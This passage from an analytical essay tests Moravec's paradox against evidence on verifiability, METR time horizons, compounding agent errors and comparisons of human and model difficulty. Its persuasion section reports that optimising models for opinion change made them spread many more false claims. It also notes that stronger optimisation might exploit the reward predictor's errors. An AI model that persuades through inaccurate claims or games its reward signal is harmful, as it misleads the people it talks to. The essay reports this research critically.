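Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He argued that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a task was whether somebody could write down the steps, as with typing or bookkeeping, whereas now it is whether somebody can verify the result, because a neural network can find the steps itself by practising. For this practice to work, he wrote, it must be possible to start again after an attempt ("resettable"), make many attempts ("efficient"),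 and score each one automatically ("rewardable").

His contrast helps explain why Moravec's account leaves out judging. The programs Moravec wrote about mostly followed rules that people had written, so it mattered much more whether anybody could state the rules than whether anybody could score the results. But one of Moravec's examples, Samuel's checkers program, does fit Karpathy's requirements. It improved by playing against itself, and a checkers game is short, has a clear winner and can restart immediately. When a robot is learning to walk, sensors can easily detect a fall, but somebody has to pick the robot up before it can try again. Simulation removes that obstacle only to the extent that the simulated floor behaves like a real one.

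Karpathy expected models to progress quickly in mathematics, code and puzzles, possibly beyond the best human experts. He said that creative work, strategic work and tasks that combine real-world knowledge with context and common sense were lagging. The human-judging claim predicts the opposite for creative work, because people can judge a short story or a slogan fairly quickly.

The two predictions may conflict less than they seem to, because a skill can "arrive" by reaching a decent standard or by surpassing the experts. Ratings from ordinary readers can train a model to write stories that please ordinary readers, but they help little beyond that point, since a reader who can't tell a good story from an excellent one can't reward the difference. An answer key works just as well on problems that few people can solve. So human judging may explain which skills reach a decent standard early,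 and machine checking may explain which skills go on to surpass the experts. This is only a possible reconciliation, and neither Wei nor Karpathy proposed it.

Karpathy later gave an example from programming that separates checking from documentation better than code as a whole does. In a talk published as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), he said that models' code generally works but is often bloated, repetitive and brittle. He had repeatedly asked models to simplify a small program he had written for training a language model, and they couldn't. He suggested that their training probably included no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. Programmers have written a great deal about keeping code simple, so a lack of text doesn't explain the weakness. Test suites, however, check whether code works, not whether it is pleasant to read. This is one programmer's impression,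 but it is what the machine-checking claim predicts.

### A letter, a bug and an expenses claim

The table below applies Wei's conditions to three tasks: writing a letter asking a council to keep a library open, fixing a bug in a program that already has good tests, and filing an expenses claim on a website the agent has never used. The scoring is informal.

| Wei's condition | Persuasive letter | Bug in tested code | Expenses claim on an unfamiliar site |
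|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | Weak, since readers differ | Strong | Fairly strong, since the company has rules |
| Check within seconds | About 30 seconds for a person, almost none for a rating model | Yes, if the tests are quick | No, the accounts department may take days |
| Many checks at once | Only with a rating model | Yes | No, unless somebody builds a copy of the site |
| Check follows real quality | Weak, since raters favour length and polish | Good, if the tests cover enough | Good, if the list of checks is complete |
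| Attempts easy to rank | Yes, from the ratings | Yes, by the share of tests passed | Yes, by the share of steps done correctly |

The bug meets all five conditions. The letter meets only the last one without help, and a rating model makes the check fast but not reliable. Yet as far as ordinary users could tell, models learned to write a decent letter before they learned to fix bugs. This suggests that machine checking didn't determine the whole order in which models gained these skills, because bug fixing would then have come well before letter writing.

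The expenses claim looks bad in the table mainly because it is hard for the agent to practise. Whether a claim is correct can be judged objectively, and on OSWorld 2.0 a program checks most of the steps in tasks like this. But an agent can't submit a thousand trial claims to a real employer, and payments are hard to undo, so someone first has to build a working copy of the website. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes this as routine software engineering that can be slow, so AI companies have outsourced much of it. According to Epoch AI, a growing number of specialised firms now build practice environments for software, computer use, mathematics and finance.

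If this is right, agents are weak at errands partly because developers haven't finished building the environments to train them in. That would help explain why scores on short computer tasks rose so quickly once developers turned to them. But training on a copied website teaches an agent about that website, and every other site has its own rules. The claim in the table is on an *unfamiliar* site, so the agent also has to apply what it learned elsewhere, and easy checking doesn't guarantee that it can.

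Developers can also combine quick, unreliable checks with slow, reliable ones. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* works out when the quick check is enough. The best policy accepts an answer if the quick check scores it above an upper threshold, rejects it if the score falls below a lower one, and sends everything in between to the slow check. In experiments on mathematical reasoning and on tasks that need a series of decisions, this was about as reliable as using the slow check every time. For expenses claims, a program might check the totals and dates, leaving a person to look only at the doubtful claims.

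### Training on changes of opinion

Researchers can measure persuasion by how far people's opinions move, without asking anyone to judge the arguments, even though persuasion seems to be a clear case for human judging. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) used this measure to find out what makes a model more persuasive. Some of the same researchers later tested models against champion debaters.

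In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 positions. A typical conversation lasted about nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion in much the same way as in the later experiments with debaters.

The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In one, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the other, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the participant's opinion. At each of the persuader's turns, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. At nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations took roughly 8,400 hours of participants' time.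 The quick ratings in the cost example took about a tenth of that time and produced nearly twice as many results.

On two open models from Meta, choosing replies in this way added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3 points, an increase of about a third. It brought the smaller model, which can run on a laptop, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Imitation made no detectable difference. The predictor helped commercial models much less, adding 0.63 points to an average of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that those models' replies may vary less, which leaves less to choose between. For comparison, they estimated that ten times as much computation in pretraining would add about 1.59 points.

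They also measured accuracy by having a model with web search rate 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The table's accuracy column shows the change in the percentage of claims it rated accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the predictor (Meta's models) | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
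| Imitating persuasive conversations (Meta's models) | +0.26, which could be chance | +4.89 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

The predictor's reward depended only on opinions, so it didn't penalise false claims. The inaccuracy seems to have been a side effect. When the researchers instructed one model to make up information, it said more false things but didn't persuade people any better. The extra persuasion came mostly from making more claims, and models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. In the combination of model, instructions and training that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the AI made about 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with an average of about one across all conditions.

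The experiments show that persuasion improves with a signal that researchers can collect fairly cheaply. Imitating 9,000 good examples didn't help but feedback on results did, which also counts against explaining the gap purely by what has been written down. However, the predictor only chose between replies and left the persuader unchanged. The researchers did not try training a model to raise the predictor's score, which might have produced larger gains or replies that exploited the predictor's errors.

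The experiments don't show that AI companies made their models persuasive in this way. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed between the two versions of GPT-4o. The newer version may have become more persuasive because human raters preferred replies full of information, or for some unrelated reason. The models that beat the debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' later experiments were commercial models instructed to persuade, so their skill was probably a by-product of general training.

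### What Karpathy added in 2026

Karpathy revised his account in April 2026 at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia. People often repeat the new version as a formula: a sudden gain in ability is roughly verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. The formula comes from a summary of the talk that a language model wrote for Karpathy, who posted it with a note that it had no glaring mistakes. In the transcript, which a model also tidied up, he put it more loosely as "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care'". The post that Karpathy (2026) wrote himself on 30 April adds only economics. He thought expected revenue determines what AI companies include in this stage of training, but wrote that he was "still not 100% satisfied" with the explanation.

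The additions deal with cases that checking alone can't explain. Chess is perfectly checkable, but Karpathy attributed GPT-4's improvement at it to the many games someone at OpenAI had added to the pretraining data. He also noted that in 2026 strong models could still recommend walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash the car. Anyone can see at a glance that this is wrong, and a program could check it against an answer key, so the question should be easy according to both claims about judging. Perhaps it was too unimportant for anyone to train on, and models had to rely on common sense.

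The formula has problems if taken literally. Nobody has said how to measure its four quantities, and two of them overlap. Companies pay attention to a skill largely because it is valuable, so multiplying attention by value partly counts the same thing twice. Because the formula multiplies its quantities, it also implies that a perfectly checkable skill that no company cares about should show no sudden gain. That seems roughly right for the car wash, but it lets a defender of the theory explain away any checkable skill that lags by saying that companies weren't interested.

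### The order from 2022 to 2026

The two claims can be combined if each applies to a different period. On this view, human-rated training, which came into wide use around 2022, produced fluent, helpful chatbots. Machine-checked training then took over and produced the rapid gains in mathematics and code.

The history of training methods broadly supports this. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* lists what developers concentrated on each year besides making models larger: human-rated training in 2022, low-compute further training on example answers in 2023, an extra stage between pretraining and the later steps in 2024, and machine-checked training in 2025. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), Karpathy explains that training on example answers and human ratings was short and used little computation, while developers could run machine-checked training for much longer because its objective scores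 are hard for a model to exploit. Machine-checked training took over computing power that they had meant for pretraining, and he thought it accounted for most of that year's progress.

The order in which the skills appeared fits less well. GPT-3 wrote fluent passages in 2020, before OpenAI used human ratings to make its models into chatbots, so the fluency came from pretraining and the ratings mainly made it useful. Coding help also came before machine-checked training. GitHub was selling Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, several months before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI could out-persuade experts only in experiments that began in October 2025, after models had reached gold-medal standard in mathematics, although nobody had run such a demanding test of persuasion before.

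The account therefore better explains when skills improved quickly than when they first appeared. Pretraining seems to have given models some ability to write nearly every kind of text that people write, including code. Ratings and automatic checks then improved some of these skills much more than others.

Several results would count against even this weaker version:

- A skill that people can't judge quickly and programs can't check at all improves as fast as mathematics did.
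- A skill with a cheap automatic check stays poor for years after companies have spent heavily on it.
- Skills that depend on readers' ratings, such as fiction, go well past the best human writers without any better way of scoring them.

To interpret the second result, we would need a record of what companies spend on each skill, made before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise we could explain any outcome by how much labs care about a skill. Spending on practice environments would be a reasonable measure. The firms that build these environments presumably know the figures, but AI companies rarely publish what they spend.

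Law is probably the best place to look for the first result. As Narayanan points out, AI can't write millions of legal arguments and find out immediately which ones are good, and models did badly at law on GDPx. If agents became good at legal work while courts still took months to decide cases and experts still needed hours to assess a brief, the ease of judging the work would not explain their improvement. The result would be harder to interpret if developers had trained models to judge legal work. Karpathy thinks almost anything can be made verifiable to some extent, and that a panel of language models could score even writing. Such a panel would be cheap to run, but somebody would still have to check whether its verdicts agreed with those of experienced lawyers.

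## Are language models weak at acting or at long tasks?

Moravec compared kinds of skill, but agents may struggle with errands and office work because those tasks are long. If an agent has a small chance of going wrong at every step, it will often fail a job of a hundred steps even when each step is easy. On this account, agents make too many mistakes for long work but aren't especially bad at acting, and they should manage longer jobs of every kind as they make fewer mistakes.

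In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, began to measure agents by the length of their tasks. It wrote that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. One of the shortest, a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a thirtyfold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

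The researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to one very slow person than the ordinary mean. For 21 tasks without such times, the researchers used their own estimates. Each agent tried every task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts.

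To turn an agent's record into one number, the researchers fitted this curve to it:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes people, *h* is the time horizon, at which the chance of success is 50%, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If an agent has a two-hour horizon and *β* is 1, the curve predicts that it will succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. It predicts 99% success only on tasks of about 73 seconds or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many very short tasks and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

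The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count a collection of short tasks as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault and understanding the next step requires remembering the earlier ones.

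### What takes people longer is harder for models

Kwa and colleagues compared the time each task takes people with the average success rate of all their models. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success (R² ≈ 0.8). Among these tasks, the ones that take people longest are the ones that models fail most often, which is the reverse of Moravec's paradox.

The result weakens the paradox less than it seems to. The tasks range from about a second to 30 hours, a factor of around a hundred thousand, so it would be very surprising if length made no difference. Length is also only one source of difficulty. Copying out a long list is slow but easy, and some people never solve a puzzle that others solve in a minute.

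The link between task length and difficulty for models is weaker still in the middle of the range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 METR tasks without assuming that difficulty for models rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose in a nearly straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

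In that flat stretch, something other than length must determine which tasks a model fails. Many ordinary computer errands take between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's tasks are not errands, so the finding doesn't apply directly to errands, but it gives reason to doubt that length explains why agents fail at short ones.

### From two seconds to about a week

METR's horizons have grown enormously since 2019:

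| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The rows are not strictly comparable. METR measured GPT-2 and o3 on its original tasks and the other three models on a larger set, which METR (2026) introduced in January. GPT-5's horizon was about 137 minutes on the original tasks and 214 minutes on the larger set, so the change of tasks alone lengthened it by more than half. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The 214-minute figure predates this change.

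The human task times are another source of uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, notes that METR treats each time as exactly known and ignores people's failed attempts. Accounting for those failures lengthened the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate of horizons is safer to quote than any one model's horizon.

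METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. The horizon is the task length at which the success curve crosses 50%, and finding it requires plenty of tasks that the agent fails about half the time. The best models now pass most of the tasks, so their curves cross 50% at lengths where METR has few tasks or none, and the estimate depends on a handful of results and the assumed shape of the curve. By February, METR (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated and in need of longer tasks. The figure of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore a lower limit rather than an estimate.

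The same model's horizon at 80% success is only about three hours, or four according to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Either figure is a better guide than the 16 hours for anyone who wants to leave an agent to work alone. Either is also better supported, because METR has many tasks that take three or four hours. Kwa and colleagues had already found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a gap of this size is normal. The 80% horizons doubled about as quickly, every 204 days compared with 207 for the 50% horizons.

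METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and that the exponential growth in time horizons continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and an estimate of how long a task would take people is weaker evidence than a timed attempt.

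### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability *s*, and a single wrong step ruins the job, it completes a job of *n* steps with probability *s* to the power *n*. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 99.9% right would look much the same on a single step, but the first finishes a 100-step job only 37% of the time and the second finishes it 90% of the time.

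An agent can also improve by catching its mistakes. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, a 1% error rate works like a 0.5% rate:

| Chance of getting a step right | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 80% | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | about 22 | about 69 |
| 99%, with half the errors repaired | 61% | about 45 | about 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 223 | about 693 |

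Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long, so an agent could appear to jump from hour-long tasks to day-long ones without learning any new skill. Su's figure of 95% for unattended work is demanding, because an agent would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time to reach it on a 100-step task.

The middle row assumes that repairs are free and always possible. An agent can correct a wrong cell in a spreadsheet, but it can't take back an email to a customer. It must also notice the error, which agents on OSWorld 2.0 often failed to do. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found some improvement from GPT-4 to o1. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4. The two samples aren't quite comparable,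 because o1 passed more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used this arithmetic to model METR's results. He assumed that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and that longer tasks have more steps. The risk of failure per minute of human time is then constant, and the 50% horizon works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

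Ord's model also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the same ratio as between 22 and 69 steps in the table. Kwa and colleagues measured a ratio between a quarter and a sixth. Agents therefore fail more short tasks than they would if their only problem were a constant risk of error that adds up over time.

### The same tasks fail every time

The arithmetic assumes that every step carries the same risk of error, whatever happened earlier and whatever the task is about. If that were true of METR's tasks, an agent would pass a task near its horizon on some attempts and fail it on others, more or less at random.

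When METR runs a model on the same task several times, the runs usually all succeed or all fail. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would agree on only about 3% of tasks, but GPT-5's runs agreed on about two thirds. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a similar result across METR's data, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

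A task that an agent fails every time probably contains something the agent can't do, such as use a tool it misunderstands or find information it never looks for. Longer tasks are more likely to contain such an obstacle, so success still falls with length. But the cause is a missing ability, which is much closer to Moravec's idea than a run of bad luck is. Retrying won't fix it, though it would help a great deal if the errors were random.

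Differences between tasks can also make an agent look as if it becomes more reliable as it works. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half its tasks, the easy ones, and 95% right on the other half. Over 100 steps it completes 90% of the easy tasks and fewer than 1% of the hard ones, about 46% in all. Over 200 steps it still completes 41%. If every task had carried the same constant risk, doubling the length would have reduced 46% to 21%. The agent's risk of error per step never changes on any given task, but its overall success rate falls slowly because almost all the successes at either length are on the easy tasks.

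Figures from OpenAI's own staff show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates that agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the risk of failure per hour were constant, agents would have succeeded at about 21% of the longer tasks.

In 2026 Ord withdrew his hypothesis that an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task, and concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao objects that a single curve of success against task length can't show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. In Zhao's model, the curve can arise even if the risk rises during a task.

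Zhao looked for the answer in the repeated runs. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout each task, succeeding twice at a two-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a four-hour task. This holds even if some tasks are much riskier than others, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. For five leading models on METR's original tasks, succeeding twice was more likely. One explanation is that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, for example because the agent loses track of what it has done. Another is that the time a task takes humans is only a loose measure of its difficulty for models. On the larger set of tasks, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao thinks settling the question requires experiments that give agents the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include.

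### Work that nobody has specified

METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Such tasks also suit machine-checked training, but real jobs are usually less tidy. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or the environment changed during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, although they were improving at about the same rate on both. Length alone doesn't explain that difference.

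The human times also depend on who does the work. The people METR timed knew nothing about the project beforehand, like a new employee or a freelancer. In a small test on METR's own software, such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. Agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would. An eight-hour horizon therefore corresponds to much less than a day's work for somebody who already knows the job.

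Naam used figures from inside AI companies to argue that METR's horizons are badly misleading about real work. He calculated that agents handled tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. He raised the OpenAI figure above the company's own to allow for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart to the newest models were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Part of that gap must come from timing experts instead of newcomers, which Naam says people had expected to account for a factor of up to ten. He believes the rest reflects the messiness of real work, but these are estimates from two companies that used different methods.

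The kind of work also matters within a single company. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Some of this difference could be due to length, if monitoring tasks tend to be shorter. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons in areas beyond software, including computer use and self-driving. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model therefore has different horizons for different kinds of work, and task length predicts success only among similar tasks.

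METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test could easily take days, so the length of the task might partly explain that failure. Length is less likely to explain why models did worse at scoring existing arguments.

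Task length does not explain failures on tasks that take people only seconds. People see almost immediately that they need to take the car to the car wash, and which tiles on a Wordle board are yellow, but capable models have got both wrong. Until recently, agents also did very badly on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, which people can solve. METR's shortest tasks are questions about software, such as the one about the shell script, so a model could pass all of them and have a time horizon of several days without being tested on problems like these.

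## Has the paradox been tested, and has it predicted anything?

Much of the evidence for a modern Moravec's paradox consists of striking examples, such as an agent that misread a yellow tile or a robot that charged at a reflection. They show that machines sometimes fail at things people find easy, but they can't show how often, because people choose which examples to repeat.

### How selection could produce the paradox

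In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan argued in January 2026 that this kind of choice explains the whole pattern. To test the paradox, somebody would have to sample tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results. Narayanan wrote that nobody had done so. In his view, researchers who say the paradox holds are thinking only of tasks that interest their field, and these come from just two of the four possible groups. The examples in this table are his, but the numbers are only illustrative.

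| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 25 tasks, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses | 25 tasks, such as playing football |
| Hard for people | 25 tasks, such as searching the web | 25 tasks, such as predicting stock prices or hit songs |

If each task scores 0 for easy and 1 for hard, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines is

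(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)),

where *a* is the number of tasks easy for both, *d* the number hard for both, and *b* and *c* the numbers in the two mixed groups. With 25 tasks in each group, the correlation is zero, so knowing that a task is hard for people says nothing about machines. If researchers ignore the tasks that are easy for both and the tasks that are hard for both, 50 tasks remain. Every one that is easy for people is hard for machines, and the other way round. The correlation is now −1, the strongest negative value possible.

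Even if researchers remember five tasks from each of those groups, the correlation is still −0.67. Selection can even reverse a positive relationship. Suppose 40 tasks are easy for both, 40 are hard for both, and each mixed group has only 10. The true correlation is +0.6. If researchers notice all 20 mixed tasks but only four from each of the larger groups, they will see a correlation of −0.43.

Narayanan gave reasons why the field would overlook these groups. Programmers solve thousands of tasks that are easy for everyone, and nobody writes about it. Tasks that defeat everyone attract little serious research, because there is almost no progress to report. But football attracts researchers because people prove every day that it is possible, and web search attracts them because it is worth a great deal of money.

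People's memories could have the same effect, even without researchers. The availability heuristic is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A computer that beats a chess champion but can't pick up the pieces is much more memorable than one that adds single digits or one that fails to forecast a war. On this argument, Moravec's examples support only the weak conclusion that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines, not the stronger one that people and machines have opposite strengths. If their strengths were opposite, we could expect people and machines to divide work neatly between them, but the weak conclusion gives no reason to expect that.

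Narayanan showed that selection could produce the pattern, but not that it did. He listed examples from all four groups without counting how many tasks each contains. If the two neglected groups were nearly empty, leaving them out would make little difference. His argument is also stronger against Pinker's slogan than against Moravec's own sentence, which compared checkers and intelligence tests with seeing and moving. For those skills, the gap was real.

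The ARC Prize Foundation deliberately designed ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, to be easy for people and hard for AI. The foundation's 2026 paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people could solve every game, while the best model at the March release scored 0.5%. The set is a useful measure of what models can't yet do, but it can't show that tasks easy for people are generally hard for machines, because the designers chose the games for that property.

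Many of the games also stopped being hard for machines within six months. By the foundation's figures, Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way. Astra scored 99.9% on a different harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in its context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models. Moravec's paradox gave no way to predict how soon machines would improve this much.

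### What Newell called a myth

People sometimes cite Allen Newell, one of the programmers of the Logic Theorist, as an early critic of Moravec's paradox. In a chapter on the history of AI, Newell (1983) described a "myth" that programmers could get machines to reason without much trouble, but would struggle to give them abilities that animals also have and that people use without thinking, such as recognition. According to this myth, he wrote, recognition was the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving was an add-on.

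Newell thought the myth arose because the AI community regarded recognition as intellectually shallow. Between about 1955 and 1965, researchers who worked with continuous quantities built systems to recognise letters, speech and pictures, while those who worked with symbols wrote programs that played games and proved theorems. Only the second group became known as the AI community. Newell gave no measurements to show that the myth was false, and he didn't say that recognition was easy.

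Other parts of the chapter, though, give some evidence against the belief that reasoning is easy. Newell wrote that by the 1970s theorem-proving programs could handle only trivial tasks, and that real mathematics seemed as far away as ever. He also admitted that AI could not do the "presumably trivial tasks we refer to as having common sense". His history fits Narayanan's objection well, because AI researchers were judging what machines could do from a range of tasks they had narrowed themselves. The main early programs each took on a single well-defined task that people found difficult, and in 1971 the field's international conference decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition.

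Newell was criticising an opinion that was already common and that Moravec had published in a similar form in 1978. He was not replying to Moravec's famous sentence, which came five years after Newell's chapter. A version of the chapter, Newell (1982), *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, is dated 10 November 1982.

### Comparing difficulty item by item

Several groups of researchers have compared human and machine difficulty, mostly for reasons unrelated to Moravec. The most informative comparison is by Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*. They gave 100 puzzles to people recruited online and to three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. There were 20 puzzles of each of five kinds: making 24 from four numbers, finding the shortest path through a maze, placing rooks on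 a chessboard, Minesweeper and Sudoku. They measured difficulty by the median time people took to answer correctly and the median number of reasoning tokens the models used to reach a valid answer.

Within each kind of puzzle, people and models mostly agreed, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72, about as high as those between one model and another. When Wang and colleagues pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlations between people and models became negative, between −0.51 and −0.32.

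The overall correlation can be negative even when the correlation within each kind of task is positive. Suppose two arithmetic puzzles take people 60 and 80 seconds and take a model 200 and 300 tokens, while two mazes take people 20 and 40 seconds and the model 900 and 1,200 tokens. Within each pair, the puzzle that takes people longer also takes the model more tokens. But the arithmetic puzzles take people longer than the mazes do and take the model fewer tokens, so the overall correlation is negative. In the actual experiment, arithmetic was the hardest kind of task for people and the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest for the models but easier than average for people.

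This looks like Moravec's paradox, with calculation on one side and finding a route on the other. But the reversal depends mostly on two of the five kinds of puzzle, so a different choice of puzzles could have weakened or removed it. Seconds and tokens are also different measures. Because the researchers chose puzzles that both people and models could solve reliably, the result is about effort, not failure.

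*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tests covered mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, pattern completion, reasoning about other people's beliefs, and mental rotation (picking the shape that matches another after turning). The tests that were harder for children also tended to be harder for models, especially the more capable ones. Within each test, the questions that were harder for children also tended to be harder for models, but only weakly. Children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions.

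Mental rotation was the clear exception. Every model did about as well as guessing on the two-option questions, including the commercial models GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, two of which got every mathematics question right. The children did better than the models at recognising turned shapes, which is close to what Moravec had in mind. The researchers shrank the pictures to 512 by 512 pixels, which may have made the test harder, and newer models may do better.

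Exam questions show a weaker relationship between what is hard for people and what is hard for models. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used more than 4,000 questions from medical licensing exams, English reading tests and the SAT, with difficulty levels taken from real students' results. It treated over 20 models as a class of students and worked out which questions were hard for them. Many questions that were difficult for students were trivial for models. The models' guesses about which questions students would find hard had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the students' results, and the models' mistakes predicted those results even less well. One reason may be that strong models get nearly everything right, so there are few mistakes to show which questions are harder.

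*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) collected the results of thousands of models on six sets of questions. On most of the sets, how hard a question was for models had little or no correlation with human measures of difficulty. The highest correlation was 0.56, between difficulty for models and answer length in a set of mathematics problems, but in several other sets, questions with longer answers were slightly easier for models. Kordi and colleagues didn't test people, so the human measures were substitutes such as school grade, question length and experts' ratings.

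Two other comparisons found moderate agreement. In *RIDE* (2025), 35 models were less accurate on competition mathematics problems with higher human difficulty ratings, with a rank correlation of −0.52 between difficulty and accuracy. *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between people's and models' scores across 19 combinations of task and language. By contrast, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found no reliable link between how consistently people mark pupils' short answers and how well models mark them. That is a less direct test, because people often disagree about a mark when the marking guide is vague, even if the question is easy.

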